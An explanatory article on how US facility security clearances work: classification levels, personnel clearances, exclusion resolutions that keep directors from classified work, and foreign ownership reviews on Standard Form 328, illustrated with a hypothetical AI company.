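# Facility security clearances and foreign-ownership agreements: who in a company may see its classified work

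## How a private company is trusted with classified information

A facility clearance is the US government's decision that a company may receive classified information. Private contractors that build weapons, write software or run laboratories for federal agencies need one before they or their employees may see any government secrets the work involves. The clearance does not extend to everyone who owns, directs or works for the company, and the rules behind it often keep directors and investors away from the classified part of the business. A board can therefore be legally responsible for a company without having the right to know about all of its work.

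### What the government classifies

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets out the classification system now in force. Its three levels differ by the harm that an official expects from unauthorized disclosure. Disclosing Confidential information could cause damage to national security, Secret information serious damage, and Top Secret information exceptionally grave damage. At every level, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials with written authority can make the original decision to classify information. Contractors carry existing markings forward, so an engineer who summarizes a Secret document in a new report marks the summary Secret.

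Sensitive information can be classified only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. It must also fall into one of eight subject categories, among them weapons systems, intelligence sources, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. A trade secret that a company develops with its own money for its own customers normally falls outside this system. A separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, covers nuclear weapons data. Obama's order also forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. It encourages people who hold classified information to challenge markings they think improper, but people without access cannot use that route.

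Some material gets stricter treatment. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the federal rule on how contractors protect classified information, groups five kinds under the name "proscribed information":

- Top Secret information
- communications security material, such as the keys that protect government messages
- Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and certain forms of uranium) and its use in generating energy
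- special access programs, which a few senior officials may create when the threat to specific information is exceptional and the ordinary rules would not protect it
- sensitive compartmented information, meaning intelligence about sources, methods or analysis that stays inside its own formal access systems

Proscribed information can be classified at any of the three levels. Restricted Data is proscribed even when marked only Confidential, while an ordinary Secret document is not. The distinction matters most to companies under foreign control, which may need a separate government finding before they can access proscribed information.

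### What a person needs before seeing it

A person may see classified information only if the government has found them eligible, they have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and they have a need-to-know. The Code of Federal Regulations also bars contractors' employees from seeing anything classified above the level of their company's own clearance.

A personnel clearance is a finding that a person is eligible for access to classified information. The applicant completes a long questionnaire, investigators check the applicant's background, and a government agency decides. The company must determine that the job requires access, and it may not request clearances just to build a reserve of cleared staff. Only US citizens can get a clearance. A non-citizen can at most get a limited authorization, in the rare case where a contract urgently needs that person's unusual skills and no suitable citizen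 is readily available. This authorization never covers Top Secret, intelligence or communications security information.

The non-disclosure agreement is a contract between the individual and the US government, so the employer cannot release anyone from it. If an employee refuses to sign, the company must deny them access to classified information and report the refusal.

Need-to-know is the narrowest of the three. Someone who lawfully holds the information must determine that the recipient needs it for a task essential to a classified contract or program. A Top Secret clearance or a senior position is therefore not enough to see a particular document. A cleared board chair with no task on a program, for example, may not read its files.

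Few applicants fail the eligibility test. Perry Russell-Hunter, who directs the Pentagon's office for clearance hearings and appeals, put the share of favorable outcomes at 98 percent, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). The figure covers only people whom an employer or agency put forward, so it is a poor guide to how a director with extensive foreign ties would fare.

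### What a facility clearance adds

Despite its name, a facility clearance is a finding about a legal entity, not its buildings. The regulation's broader term is "entity eligibility determination." The finding sets the highest level of classified information the company may receive. The company needs a second approval to store any, and some cleared companies keep no classified material on their own premises.

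Personal and facility clearances do not substitute for each other. An engineer with a personal Top Secret clearance cannot work on a classified contract for an employer that has no facility clearance. A company's Top Secret facility clearance does not give its uncleared accountants, shareholders or directors access to classified information.

Two companies that sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement choose who may see the information, and they can change the list or waive the agreement. If a director wants to read a contract covered by such an agreement, the dispute is usually with management. But management has no power to let a director read a classified contract, and anyone who handed it over could face criminal penalties.

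Access under export controls depends on a person's nationality and immigration status. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which the State Department administers, restrict the release of technical data about military equipment to foreign persons, even when the data is unclassified and the person is in the United States. An American director with no clearance may read an unclassified drawing of a missile part, but a foreign director of the same company normally needs the State Department's authorization first. A permanent resident of the United States counts as a US person under the regulations and may read the drawing too. None of the three may read a Secret drawing, and the permanent resident cannot get an ordinary clearance.

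### How the program arose and who runs it

Before 1960, a company executive could lose a clearance, and with it a career, without seeing the evidence. William Lewis Greene was vice president and general manager of Engineering and Research Corporation, which made flight simulators and rocket launchers that the Navy used. In 1951 a military board warned the company that it could lose its own clearances because of doubts about Greene, whom unnamed informants had linked to Communists in the 1940s. An appeal board authorized him to do Secret work in 1952. The following year the Secretary of the Navy, without a hearing, told the company to keep Greene out of any plant doing classified Navy work, and the company dismissed him because it had no work left for him. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court held that neither the President nor Congress had authorized the armed services to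 take away a person's job without a chance to confront and cross-examine the accusers.

President Dwight Eisenhower issued new rules eight months later. The Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 10865* (1960) requires the government to give written reasons to an industry applicant it means to refuse, and to let the applicant reply, appear with a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses, with exceptions for confidential informants and national security. The order does not give anyone a right to apply. Agencies went on running separate programs for their contractors until President George H. W. Bush merged them into the National Industrial Security Program. Under the National Archives' *Executive Order 12829* (1993), the program is meant to protect secrets held by industry to the same standard as those held by the executive branch, and to spare companies redundant requirements. The program's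 first handbook was the Department of Defense's *NISP Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (1995). The department turned the manual into a federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, published in December 2020. It took effect on February 24, 2021, and contractors had six months to comply with most of it.

Five "cognizant security agencies" share responsibility for the program. ISOO's *32 CFR Part 2004 National Industrial Security Directive* (2018) lists them, and the 1993 executive order, as later amended, divides the work among them.

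| Agency | Main responsibility |
|---|---|
| Department of Defense | Issues the manual; clears and inspects contractors for itself and, by agreement, for other agencies |
| Department of Energy | Controls access to Restricted Data |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Controls access to nuclear information in its own programs |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Controls access to sensitive compartmented information |
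| Department of Homeland Security | Shares classified information with operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power plants |

The National Security Agency is not on the list, but it controls communications security information, so some foreign-controlled companies need its consent as well.

Most contractors deal with a single office, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). The Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War, delegates to DCSA its powers. According to *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), DCSA acts for the department and 35 other agencies, oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the federal government's classified contracts. In fiscal year 2025, it had 479 people on this work and completed a little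 over 4,600 security reviews. At that rate, a facility is reviewed about once every 32 months on average, while Defense Department guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months. Between reviews, the company's own cleared managers do most of the checking.

ISOO, part of the National Archives, oversees the whole program. It writes directives that bind the agencies, can inspect agencies and contractors, and reports to the President every year. Under the 1993 order, an agency head can ask the National Security Council to deny ISOO's director access to information whose release would pose an exceptional risk, and the director has no access while the council decides.

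According to ISOO's minutes, industry members of the program's advisory committee complained at its March 2026 meeting that they had received no formal guidance on executive orders, some dating from January 2025, that removed clearances from former senior intelligence officials who sit on company boards. A company can thus lose a cleared director for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. The same members were preparing recommendations for a modernized program under the name "NISP 2.0."

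### Boards, officers and voting stock

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors to govern it. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions. Officers, such as the chief executive and the chief financial officer, run the business from day to day, and one person can be both an officer and a director.

Voting stock is stock that carries a vote in the election of directors. An investor who holds only nonvoting shares can own much of a company's value without having a vote on who sits on its board. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a company that owns a majority of another's voting stock as its parent, and the other company as its subsidiary. If a manufacturer holds 51 of a software firm's 100 voting shares, the software firm is its subsidiary, even if other investors supplied most of the money. Parent and subsidiary remain separate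 legal entities, usually with separate boards. The government considers each one's eligibility for access to classified information separately, so a corporate group can confine its classified work to one subsidiary.

Directors normally have a right to full information because the law makes them responsible for the whole business. In Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, the corporation statute places a company's affairs under the board's direction and lets a director inspect its books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the position. Shareholders have a much narrower right. Directors need information to judge the budgets and executive pay they approve, and if managers could choose what the board sees, they would in effect be supervising themselves.

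That right does not extend to classified information. A board seat is not one of the three conditions of access, and state corporate law cannot grant a clearance.

Two separate mechanisms restrict a board's access to classified information. The first is an exclusion resolution, in which the board, with the government's agreement, formally certifies that a named director or officer, American or foreign, will not have access to classified information. The same kind of resolution can exclude a parent company. The second is a mitigation agreement, which is used when a foreign investor's stake or influence could expose classified information. It limits the power of that investor, and of any directors it appoints, over the company and its classified work.

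## Getting a facility clearance, and which directors it can leave out

### Finding a sponsor

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. An agency or an already cleared contractor that wants to give it classified work must sponsor it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, sponsorship can begin as early as the bidding stage if bidders must see classified information to compete. An agency may also award the contract before the company is cleared, but it may not release anything classified to the company until the clearance is granted.

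The Defense Department's instructions to DCSA are in a procedures manual, DoDM 5220.32, which the Department of the Air Force's *National Industrial Security Program* (2026) reprints word for word. The sponsor states the clearance level the work requires and attaches evidence of the need, such as a statement of work or a request for proposals. A company whose staff don't have to read classified material may still need a clearance if they could not avoid seeing or overhearing it. A prime contractor, which signs directly with the government, needs one even when subcontractors will do all the classified work. An uncleared AI company therefore cannot avoid the process by signing a classified contract and passing the classified work to a cleared partner.

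According to DCSA's *The Facility Clearance Process* (2024), the agency receives nearly 2,300 sponsorships a year and rejects half of them. Companies whose sponsorships it accepts then submit a package of documents, and DCSA rejects more than 70 percent of those packages. It still issues about 1,200 facility clearances a year, roughly the number of sponsorships it accepts, so most companies whose packages are rejected probably correct them and succeed on a later attempt.

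### The eligibility tests

The regulation sets nine conditions for getting and keeping a facility clearance. The company must:

- need access to classified information for a legitimate US or foreign government requirement
- exist under the laws of the United States, a state, a US territory or a recognized tribe
- be located in the United States or its territories
- have a record of integrity and lawful conduct in business
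- have three security officials who are eligible for access and free to take part in government contracts
- not be under foreign ownership, control or influence to a degree inconsistent with the national interest
- keep enough cleared employees to run its security program
- not pose an unacceptable risk to national security
- meet any further access requirements that the law or the responsible agency sets

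None of these conditions concerns the share of directors, shareholders or employees who hold clearances. A company needs "enough" cleared employees to run its security program, and a small staff can meet that requirement.

DCSA uses the company's bylaws, an organization chart and ownership records that account for 100 percent of the shares to determine who controls the company. It looks for formal powers, whether or not anyone has used them. The company also completes Standard Form 328, a certificate about its foreign interests, and signs a security agreement with the Defense Department.

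### Who must hold a clearance

Key management personnel are the people whose authority could affect a cleared company or its classified contracts. Every cleared company has at least three such posts, although one employee may hold more than one of them:

- The senior management official has ultimate authority over the facility and is usually the chief executive or president.
- The facility security officer supervises day-to-day protection of classified information.
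- The insider threat program senior official runs the program for detecting employees who might misuse their access.

All three need a personnel clearance at the level of the facility clearance and, apart from exceptional cases, must be US citizens. The senior management official must remain fully informed about the facility's classified operations and may not delegate accountability for them. In a corporation, this official normally reports to the board, although most directors may not be allowed to hear some of what the official is required to know.

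The list of key managers also includes majority owners and any other officials with direct or indirect authority to influence the company's management or its classified work. This normally includes the directors. The government can either require each of these people to have a clearance or let the company exclude them from access.

The procedures manual narrows that choice. DCSA must process for a clearance anyone, including a shareholder, who actually exercises management authority over the facility. A founder who holds most of the votes and directs the business without formal office could fall under this rule. Exclusion is the default for an ordinary director, because key managers who neither need access nor hold positions from which they could harm classified contracts "will be formally excluded."

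### Whether the chair needs one

Under the procedures manual, DCSA must clear a corporation's chair of the board at the level of the facility clearance, although the federal regulation does not single out the chair. If the position rotates under the bylaws, every director who could fill it also needs a clearance, but of these directors, only the current chair must be cleared before the company receives its facility clearance.

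DCSA repeats the rule in its guidance to companies and adds that if a corporation has not appointed a chair, a majority of its directors need clearances. The manual's provisions on corporations don't include this requirement, so it appears to be DCSA's own practice. A corporation without a chair would therefore need clearances for more of its directors.

Other kinds of organization have their own rules. The table shows who, besides the three security officials, needs a clearance, according to the Department of the Air Force edition of the manual.

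| Organization | Additional people who need clearances |
|---|---|
| Corporation | The chair, and any director who could rotate into the chair |
| Limited liability company | The chair of its board, and members with power to sign contracts for the company |
| Partnership | As a rule all general partners, or only the executive committee if the partners have fully delegated management to it |
| University | The chair, any board member who could serve as temporary chair, and the chair of an executive committee with delegated powers |

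The rule on chairs is an instruction to DCSA, so the Defense Department can change it without amending the federal regulation that binds companies directly. A revision is under way. According to ISOO, Jeff Spinnanger, the department's representative on the program's advisory committee, announced at a March 2026 meeting that new versions of the manual's first two volumes would go out for a month of review. DCSA also had a new facility clearance handbook in draft. Industry members complained at the same meeting that a separate policy on clearances for key managers had been in development for more than three years.

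### Interim and final decisions

DCSA can grant an interim facility clearance once the key managers who need personal clearances have interim ones, any foreign-influence problem is resolved and the company meets the other conditions. An interim Secret clearance does not cover communications security material, Restricted Data or NATO information, and an interim Top Secret clearance covers them only up to the Secret level. The government can withdraw a key manager's interim eligibility without appeal, and the company must then remove that person from the post or lose its own interim clearance.

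The final facility clearance depends on the key managers' final clearances, which can take most of a year. According to ClearanceJobs, a news site for cleared workers, DCSA told the advisory committee in 2026 that Top Secret cases took 243 days on average, including 97 days for the investigation and 126 for the decision. Secret cases took 59 days for the investigation and 117 for the decision.

Older statistics show shorter times because they leave out the slowest cases. In PAC's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)*, a report from the federal council that tracks clearance reform, the fastest 90 percent of cases across the government averaged 92 days for Secret and 205 for Top Secret. The two sets of numbers cover different cases, so the gap between them does not show that the process has slowed down.

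DCSA's own review of the company should take much less time if the agency meets its goals. In a plan published in June, DCSA (2026) aims to finish vetting 90 percent of companies within 14 days of receiving their packages and the rest within 30. Where a company must take steps to reduce a risk, DCSA wants them in place within another 45 days on average. These targets are for a new computer system that the agency expects to have fully working by the end of fiscal year 2027, and don't measure current speed. They also exclude the time spent finding a sponsor and, probably, the time a company spends correcting a rejected package.

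A company cannot keep a facility clearance as a credential for future business. It may not advertise the clearance. If it goes 12 months without classified work or access and has no immediate prospect of a classified contract, DCSA ends the clearance after 30 days' notice.

### What an exclusion resolution certifies

The regulation prescribes the wording of an exclusion resolution, and the board must send the government a copy. In the resolution, the board states that the director will not need or have any of the classified information disclosed to the company, and that the company can effectively keep it from them. The board also states that the director does not hold a position that would enable them to "adversely affect the organization's policies or practices" in performing classified contracts.

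Inspectors can easily check the claim about access by looking at who has keys, accounts and invitations to classified meetings. The claim about power is much harder to reconcile with what directors do.

Every director can vote on whether to dismiss the chief executive, cut the security budget or leave a contract. Directors are on the list of key managers because they can influence how the company is run. If the certificate meant that a director had no power at all over classified contracts, hardly any director could be excluded. But DCSA tells companies that they may exclude directors, so it must read the certificate more narrowly.

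One possible reading is that a single director cannot do much alone, since the certificate covers one person's position and one vote out of nine does not decide anything. But if a company excludes eight of its nine directors, those eight can together do everything that, according to the resolutions, each of them is not in a position to do. The prescribed wording does not address their combined power.

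Another reading emphasizes the word "adversely." On this reading, hard questions about cost, legality or staffing don't count, because they are normal supervision and should not harm a well-run contract. This is probably closer to what the drafters intended, but the regulation does not define the phrase. Suppose an excluded director persuades the board to stop the company's AI model from being used to select military targets. The director may see this as responsible oversight, while the agency that bought the model sees it as damage to its contract. It is unclear from the regulation which of them is right.

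A company could remove the doubt by giving decisions about classified contracts to the chief executive or to cleared directors. The certificate would then be accurate because the excluded directors had given up some of their power. The drawback is that they would still be legally responsible for supervising the company. The regulation does not require such a transfer for individual directors, and a board that adopts the standard wording without discussing the point may not notice what it has certified.

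The procedures manual allows a company to exclude a director only if the director has no harmful influence, but its model resolution covers only access. A company that copies the model resolution would leave out the claim about influence, which is the harder of the two. The regulation's wording is safer to use because the regulation applies to the company directly.

### Partial and temporary exclusion

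A company can exclude a director from higher levels of classified information while still allowing access to lower levels. If the company has a Top Secret clearance, for example, a director might hold a Secret clearance and be excluded from Top Secret material. The board then certifies that the director will not have Top Secret access and cannot adversely affect Top Secret contracts. The director could still be briefed on the company's Secret work if they had a need-to-know.

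Temporary exclusion is for changes in management. When a cleared company appoints a new chief executive who has no clearance, its board can exclude that person while the government decides whether to clear them. In the meantime, a cleared employee must be able to carry out the new executive's security duties. The board cannot temporarily exclude the facility security officer or the insider threat official, so the company must always have cleared people in those posts.

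The temporary certificate for exclusion from all classified information addresses a person's access but not their influence over the company. The omission makes sense because no board could truthfully certify that its chief executive has no power over the company's contracts. It also lets a company operate for months under a chief executive who is not allowed to see its classified work. Top Secret cases average 243 days, so the exclusion could last for much of a new executive's first year. The regulation sets no limit and leaves the duration to the responsible agency.

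### Excluding a parent company

A parent company that needs a clearance must have one at the same level as its subsidiary's or higher. If the parent has no classified work of its own, the procedures manual requires it to be excluded, and every company further up the chain of ownership is normally excluded too.

The parent's board adopts a resolution that excludes the parent from all classified information and gives the subsidiary full authority to act independently in everything related to protecting it. The subsidiary formally acknowledges the resolution. The parent must still give DCSA its governing documents, ownership records, a list of its key managers with their citizenship, and information about its foreign interests.

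This wording is clearer than the certificate for individual directors because it specifies which decisions the parent gives up, without stating that a majority owner has no influence. The parent can still appoint the subsidiary's directors and set its budget, but it cannot order the subsidiary to show it a classified document or relax security rules.

A company cannot get the same result by putting classified work in an internal division. A division is part of the same legal entity, and if a branch office has a clearance, the company's head office needs one at the same level.

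### Directors who are not US citizens

A company can get a facility clearance with non-citizens on its board if any foreign influence is within acceptable limits. But the procedures manual requires the board to exclude each non-citizen director from access to classified information, and to establish that the director's position does not allow them to harm classified contracts. The senior management official must be a citizen, so a company with a foreign chief executive would need to give that role and its authority to someone else.

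The limited access authorization for non-citizens is unlikely to help a director. It requires a rare skill, which a cryptographer might have, but general experience supervising companies almost certainly would not count. A senior official at the contracting agency must also approve it, and it covers only information that the government may release to the person's home country. Non-citizens cannot get temporary access while they wait for a decision.

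### Why a company cannot simply clear everyone

Companies must limit clearance requests to the minimum number of employees and consultants needed to operate efficiently under their contracts. DCSA's *FAQs* also advise facility security officers to keep reviewing how many employees hold clearances, to avoid having too many.

A company may request clearances only for its employees and consultants, and most outside directors are neither. Outside directors who get clearances usually do so as key managers whom DCSA has identified as needing them for the company to qualify for a facility clearance. A board can argue for clearing more of its members than DCSA requires, but the regulation gives it no right to those extra clearances.

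### An example with nine directors

A hypothetical AI company has 3,000 employees and nine directors, with the chief executive counted in both groups. Two of the other directors are not US citizens. All the shareholders are American, and the company wins a Secret contract that needs 60 engineers and analysts.

Those 60 people need clearances. The chief executive also needs one, as senior management official, and so do two more employees who serve as facility security officer and insider threat official. That makes 63 people, or 2.1 percent of the workforce. If the board excludes the other eight directors, only one director can see any of the classified work.

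The regulation permits this result, but the current rule on chairs allows it only if the chief executive also chairs the board. The table shows how the numbers change under other arrangements.

| Who chairs the board | Directors with clearances | Directors excluded | Total people with clearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive | 1 | 8 | 63 |
| Another director, who is a US citizen | 2 | 7 | 64 |
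| Each of the seven US citizens in turn | 7 | 2 | 69 |
| Nobody | 5 | 4 | 67 |

If the chair is not also the chief executive and holds a clearance, the company has a second director who can be told about the contract, as far as need-to-know allows. The chief executive has a much stronger claim to the information, because the regulation requires the senior management official to stay fully informed. In practice, the chair may learn little more than the seven excluded directors do.

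All of this can happen without a foreign investor. The two non-citizens could not have received ordinary clearances, but the company may exclude the other directors simply because they do not need access. Replacing the two non-citizens with Americans would not change the first two rows of the table.

The company could reduce the number further by moving the contract into a subsidiary with its own chief executive, security officials and board. The subsidiary's chair would need a clearance, and the parent would be excluded as a company. Neither the parent's chief executive nor any of its nine directors would need a clearance unless DCSA found that someone at the parent was actually running the cleared business.

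## Deciding whether foreign investors create a security problem

The AI company in the example had only American shareholders. If foreigners held some of its shares, DCSA would also have to decide whether any of them could use that position to obtain classified information or damage a classified contract. The rules call this problem foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). According to GAO, foreign entities make thousands of illicit attempts a year to obtain classified information and technology from US industry. Investing in a company is one possible route, but the purchase itself can be legal.

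### The legal test

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a US company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting the company's management or operations in a way that could lead to unauthorized access to classified information or harm a classified contract. A foreign interest is a foreign government or its representative, a business organized under foreign law, or a person who is not a US citizen or national. Permanent residents therefore count as foreign interests, although export-control rules treat them as US persons.

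A foreign investor's power over a company can come from shares, a contract or the ability to influence the appointment of even one director. This power counts even if the investor has never used it. An investor that has not used its veto for ten years could start using it under pressure from its home government, and by then it would be too late to negotiate safeguards.

The regulation appears to contain a drafting error. It first refers to any "foreign interest," but then to power that "the foreign government" exercises or could exercise. A literal reading could exclude private foreign investors. The matching section of ISOO's directive to agencies, eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, uses "foreign interest" in both places. So does the Defense Department's procedures manual, whose second volume tells DCSA how to handle these cases. A company would be unwise to rely on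 the narrower reading.

No percentage of foreign ownership automatically disqualifies a company. A foreign investor with 40 percent of the shares but no votes or special rights may have less power than one with 3 percent and a veto over the budget. The manual links certain remedies to certain levels of ownership and control, but those levels are not binding, and DCSA can reject or change any plan a company proposes.

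### The eight factors

The regulation lists eight factors for DCSA to consider together:

- any record of economic or government espionage against US targets
- enforcement actions for transferring technology without authorization
- the record of compliance with US laws, regulations and contracts
- the type and sensitivity of the information the company would receive
- the source, nature and extent of the foreign involvement, including whether foreigners hold a majority or minority at any level of the ownership chain
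- security and information-sharing agreements between the United States and the foreign country
- full or partial ownership or control by a foreign government
- anything else that shows a foreign interest could control or influence the company

The regulation does not assign weights to these factors. DCSA uses them to decide whether the company is under FOCI, whether it can be eligible for classified information and what protection it would need. Two companies with identical shareholdings can therefore receive different decisions if their investors come from different countries or their contracts differ in sensitivity.

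Under the manual, DCSA considers where an investor is incorporated, where it has its main place of business, and any country that provides a substantial part of its revenue. A Dutch investor that earns most of its money in China could raise concerns about both countries.

DCSA also requests counterintelligence assessments of the company and every business in its ownership chain. The company may never see them, because DCSA needs permission from the agencies that own the information to release the material it considered. The company has 30 days to appeal in writing to DCSA's director, but it may have to contest the finding without knowing all of the evidence.

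### Standard Form 328, question by question

A company reports its foreign ties on Standard Form 328, whose current revision is dated February 2026 (GSA, *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests*, 2026). This revision has nine questions, according to Jones's *FOCI and the SF-328*, a guide for employers of cleared workers. Jones lists the same percentage thresholds as the previous version, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025), whose instructions explain what companies must attach.

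| Question | Subject | The company answers "yes" if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foreign shareholders | A foreign person directly or indirectly owns 5 percent or more of any class of shares or of the total capital commitment |
| 2 | Holdings abroad | The company directly or indirectly owns 10 percent or more of a foreign business |
| 3 | Foreign directors and managers | There are any |
| 4 | Power over appointments or decisions | A foreign person has such power, used or not |
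| 5 | Contracts and understandings | It has any with a foreign person |
| 6 | Debt | It owes any money or obligation to a foreign person |
| 7 | Foreign income | In the last fiscal year, one foreign person provided 5 percent or more of its revenue or net income, or foreign persons together provided 15 percent or more |
| 8 | Shared positions | One of its directors or managers also works for, advises or represents a foreign person |
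| 9 | Other influence | It knows of anything else that could give a foreign person influence over its government work |

If a company answers "yes," DCSA examines how much the foreign connection matters. The answer alone does not disqualify the company. Almost any large technology business would have to answer "yes" to question 5, because it has at least one foreign supplier or customer.

For question 1, the company must list owners by name, citizenship and country, and give each owner's percentage of the votes and of the equity. If several investors from one country, or several affiliated investors, together hold 5 percent or more, the company must identify each of them. Five unrelated investors from the same country with 1 percent each would reach the 5 percent threshold.

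If 5 percent or more of a class of voting stock is in the names of brokers or other nominees instead of the real owners, the company must identify any foreign institution that holds 5 percent or more of the voting stock. It must also report whether any investor has influenced or tried to influence appointments or strategy. For shares held in a trust, the company must name the trustees, the beneficiaries and the person who created the trust.

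Question 2 covers businesses the US company owns abroad, because these can also expose it to foreign influence. The company must state whether it uses them for software development, research or administrative services, and which of its own staff help manage them.

Question 3 covers foreign directors, even if the board has excluded them from classified information. The company must describe their duties, immigration status and past professional, academic or family ties to its managers and owners. The company must answer "yes" to question 4 if a foreign shareholder, even one who is not on the board, has the right to appoint a director or block a merger. It must also explain whether the shareholder can act alone or needs someone else's consent.

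Question 5 covers side letters, which are private agreements that give one investor rights the others do not have. A company with many small foreign contracts unrelated to defense can report totals by country if those contracts represent less than 5 percent of its gross income. But it must always identify foreign suppliers whose products it uses in government contracts, and foreign providers of services such as information technology, recruiting, accounting and legal advice. A nonprofit must also identify foreigners with special rights or representation.

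Lenders can gain power over a company without owning shares. In its answer to question 6, the company must disclose collateral, any default and any loan terms that would let an outsider take over its operations. A loan from a US bank counts if a foreign person owns or controls the bank.

A company whose owners are all American may still have to answer "yes" to Question 7. An AI company that gets a fifth of its revenue from subscribers abroad would have to, even if each one accounts for only a tiny share. A single foreign customer providing a fifth of the revenue would be a more serious concern, since it could threaten to leave.

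Question 8 of Standard Form 328 applies to an American director who also sits on a foreign company's board. Since May 2025, the form has included a separate statement of foreign affiliations (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025, *DCSA Releases Updated Standard Form 328, Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests*). Each such person must state how much time they spend on the foreign job and how often they visit the foreign business.

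Question 9 covers whatever the other eight miss. Knowingly giving a false answer is a crime, and a company can lose its clearance over a misleading omission. The official estimate for completing the form is 100 minutes on average. Jones reasonably treats that as a minimum for companies with significant foreign ownership, because they also have to collect shareholder agreements, charts and governing documents.

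### Tracing ownership through funds

In investment funds, investors known as limited partners usually provide most of the money, while a general partner or manager chooses the investments and votes the shares. The company must therefore give DCSA a chart of every entity above it and, where ownership and control differ, show both structures.

Suppose two funds each hold 20 percent of a company's votes. The first has an American manager but raised 60 percent of its money abroad, so foreigners indirectly own 12 percent of the company. They cast no votes if they are truly passive. The second fund has only American money, but its foreign manager controls 20 percent of the company's votes. The second fund is the greater concern because the legal test is about power.

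The form uses the definition of a foreign person from the rules for reviewing foreign investment. That definition includes any entity that a foreign person controls or could control, so a fund organized in Delaware can be a foreign person if its manager is one. JD Supra's *Definition of Foreign Person and Application to Investment Entities* explains that the analysis under those rules covers the fund's domicile, its manager's location, and its investors' nationalities, stakes and rights. An investor that can dismiss the manager or obtain technical information from the company is not passive, even if it is a limited partner.

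A company may have to disclose even passive foreign investors, because question 1 covers indirect ownership. For example, a foreign limited partner that provided 25 percent of the money in a fund that owns 20 percent of the company indirectly owns 5 percent of the company, which is enough to require disclosure.

Under the manual, DCSA can refuse a clearance if nobody can adequately identify a foreign owner of 5 percent or more, for example one who invests through a hedge fund. Fund managers may not want to reveal their investors' names, so a company that expects to seek classified work should secure the right to this information before it accepts a fund's money.

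### Nonvoting and convertible shares

The 5 percent threshold applies to each class of shares. If a foreign investor holds 6 percent of a company's nonvoting stock, the company must disclose the holding, even if that class makes up only a small part of the company's value.

Nonvoting shares reduce an investor's power, but they may come with a veto over a sale, access to internal information or the right to send an observer to board meetings, so DCSA would need to read the investment agreements as well as the list of shareholders.

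Convertible securities let their holder exchange debt or nonvoting stock for other shares, often voting ones. For convertible debt, the company must report what percentage a foreign lender would own after conversion. ISOO's directive counts power that a foreign interest could use, even if it isn't using it. A lender that has no votes but can convert its loan into shares with 25 percent of the votes is therefore already a potential problem. The concern should be weaker if conversion depends on an event outside the lender's control, such as a regulator's approval, but the regulation has no specific rule for this.

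### Foreign governments as owners

A sovereign wealth fund invests a state's money. DCSA may examine its stake more closely than a private investor's stake of the same size, because the factors DCSA considers include partial government ownership. The fund may want only financial returns, but the state that owns it can also have an intelligence service and military interests.

If a foreign government effectively owns or controls a company, the Defense Department cannot give that company a contract involving proscribed information without a waiver from the Secretary of Defense or a delegate. The procedures manual makes an exception if the company adopts an agreement that transfers the owner's votes to cleared Americans. A small stake without special rights would not normally amount to effective control.

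### The example with foreign shareholders

Suppose the nine-director AI company now has three large outside investors and one class of voting shares. One of its two non-citizen directors represents the foreign company that owns 14 percent. All the other shareholders are American.

| Investor | Stake | Board seats | Foreign ownership | Votes under foreign control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign fund | 8% | 0 | 8% | 8% |
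| Foreign company | 14% | 1 | 14% | 14% |
| US-managed fund with 60% foreign money | 20% | 0 | 12% | 0% |
| Other shareholders | 58% | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 9 | 34% | 22% |

Foreigners own about a third of the company but control fewer than a quarter of its votes. The company must answer "yes" to question 1 because of the sovereign fund and the foreign company, to question 3 because of the two non-citizen directors, and to question 4 because the foreign company can appoint a director. It must also answer "yes" to question 5 because it has shareholder agreements with foreign investors. If the foreign company's representative is also one of that company's executives, the answer to question 8 is "yes" too.

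The US-managed fund is harder to report. The company must disclose any foreign investor, or group of investors from one country, that provided at least a quarter of the fund's money. If the foreign money came in small amounts from a dozen countries, it might be that no person or national group holds 5 percent of the company. Giving DCSA the fund's full structure would still be safer than leaving it out.

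DCSA would probably worry most about the foreign company, even though the fund's stake is larger, because the foreign company can appoint a director, which is a kind of power the legal test mentions. Replacing its representative with an American would not remove that power, because the foreign company would still choose who held the seat. The company they invested in would probably need a mitigation agreement designed for an investor with a board seat but no control.

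The sovereign fund's 8 percent would matter more if a side letter gave the fund a veto or access to technical information. The fund's country would matter too. If that country's government also owned the foreign company, DCSA could reasonably treat the two as one investor with 22 percent of the votes and a board seat.

The US-managed fund would cause less concern if its manager were independent and its foreign investors were passive. If one foreign investor had provided half the fund's money and could dismiss its manager, that investor would indirectly own 10 percent of the company and have influence over the fund's 20 percent of the votes.

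### When circumstances change

A cleared company must update the form when significant information changes. DCSA can require different protection if the company has new owners or debts, or if the foreign intelligence threat changes. A company can therefore face new restrictions because relations with an investor's country have worsened, even if its shareholders are the same.

A cleared company must notify DCSA when it begins negotiating a merger with or sale to a foreign buyer. The notice must include a plan for dealing with the foreign influence.

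DCSA treats new applicants more strictly than companies that already have a clearance. An applicant under FOCI cannot receive classified information until effective safeguards are in place. A cleared company may keep its clearance while it negotiates in good faith, as long as there is no sign that classified information is at risk. A company has 30 days to submit a plan after DCSA notifies it that it needs one.

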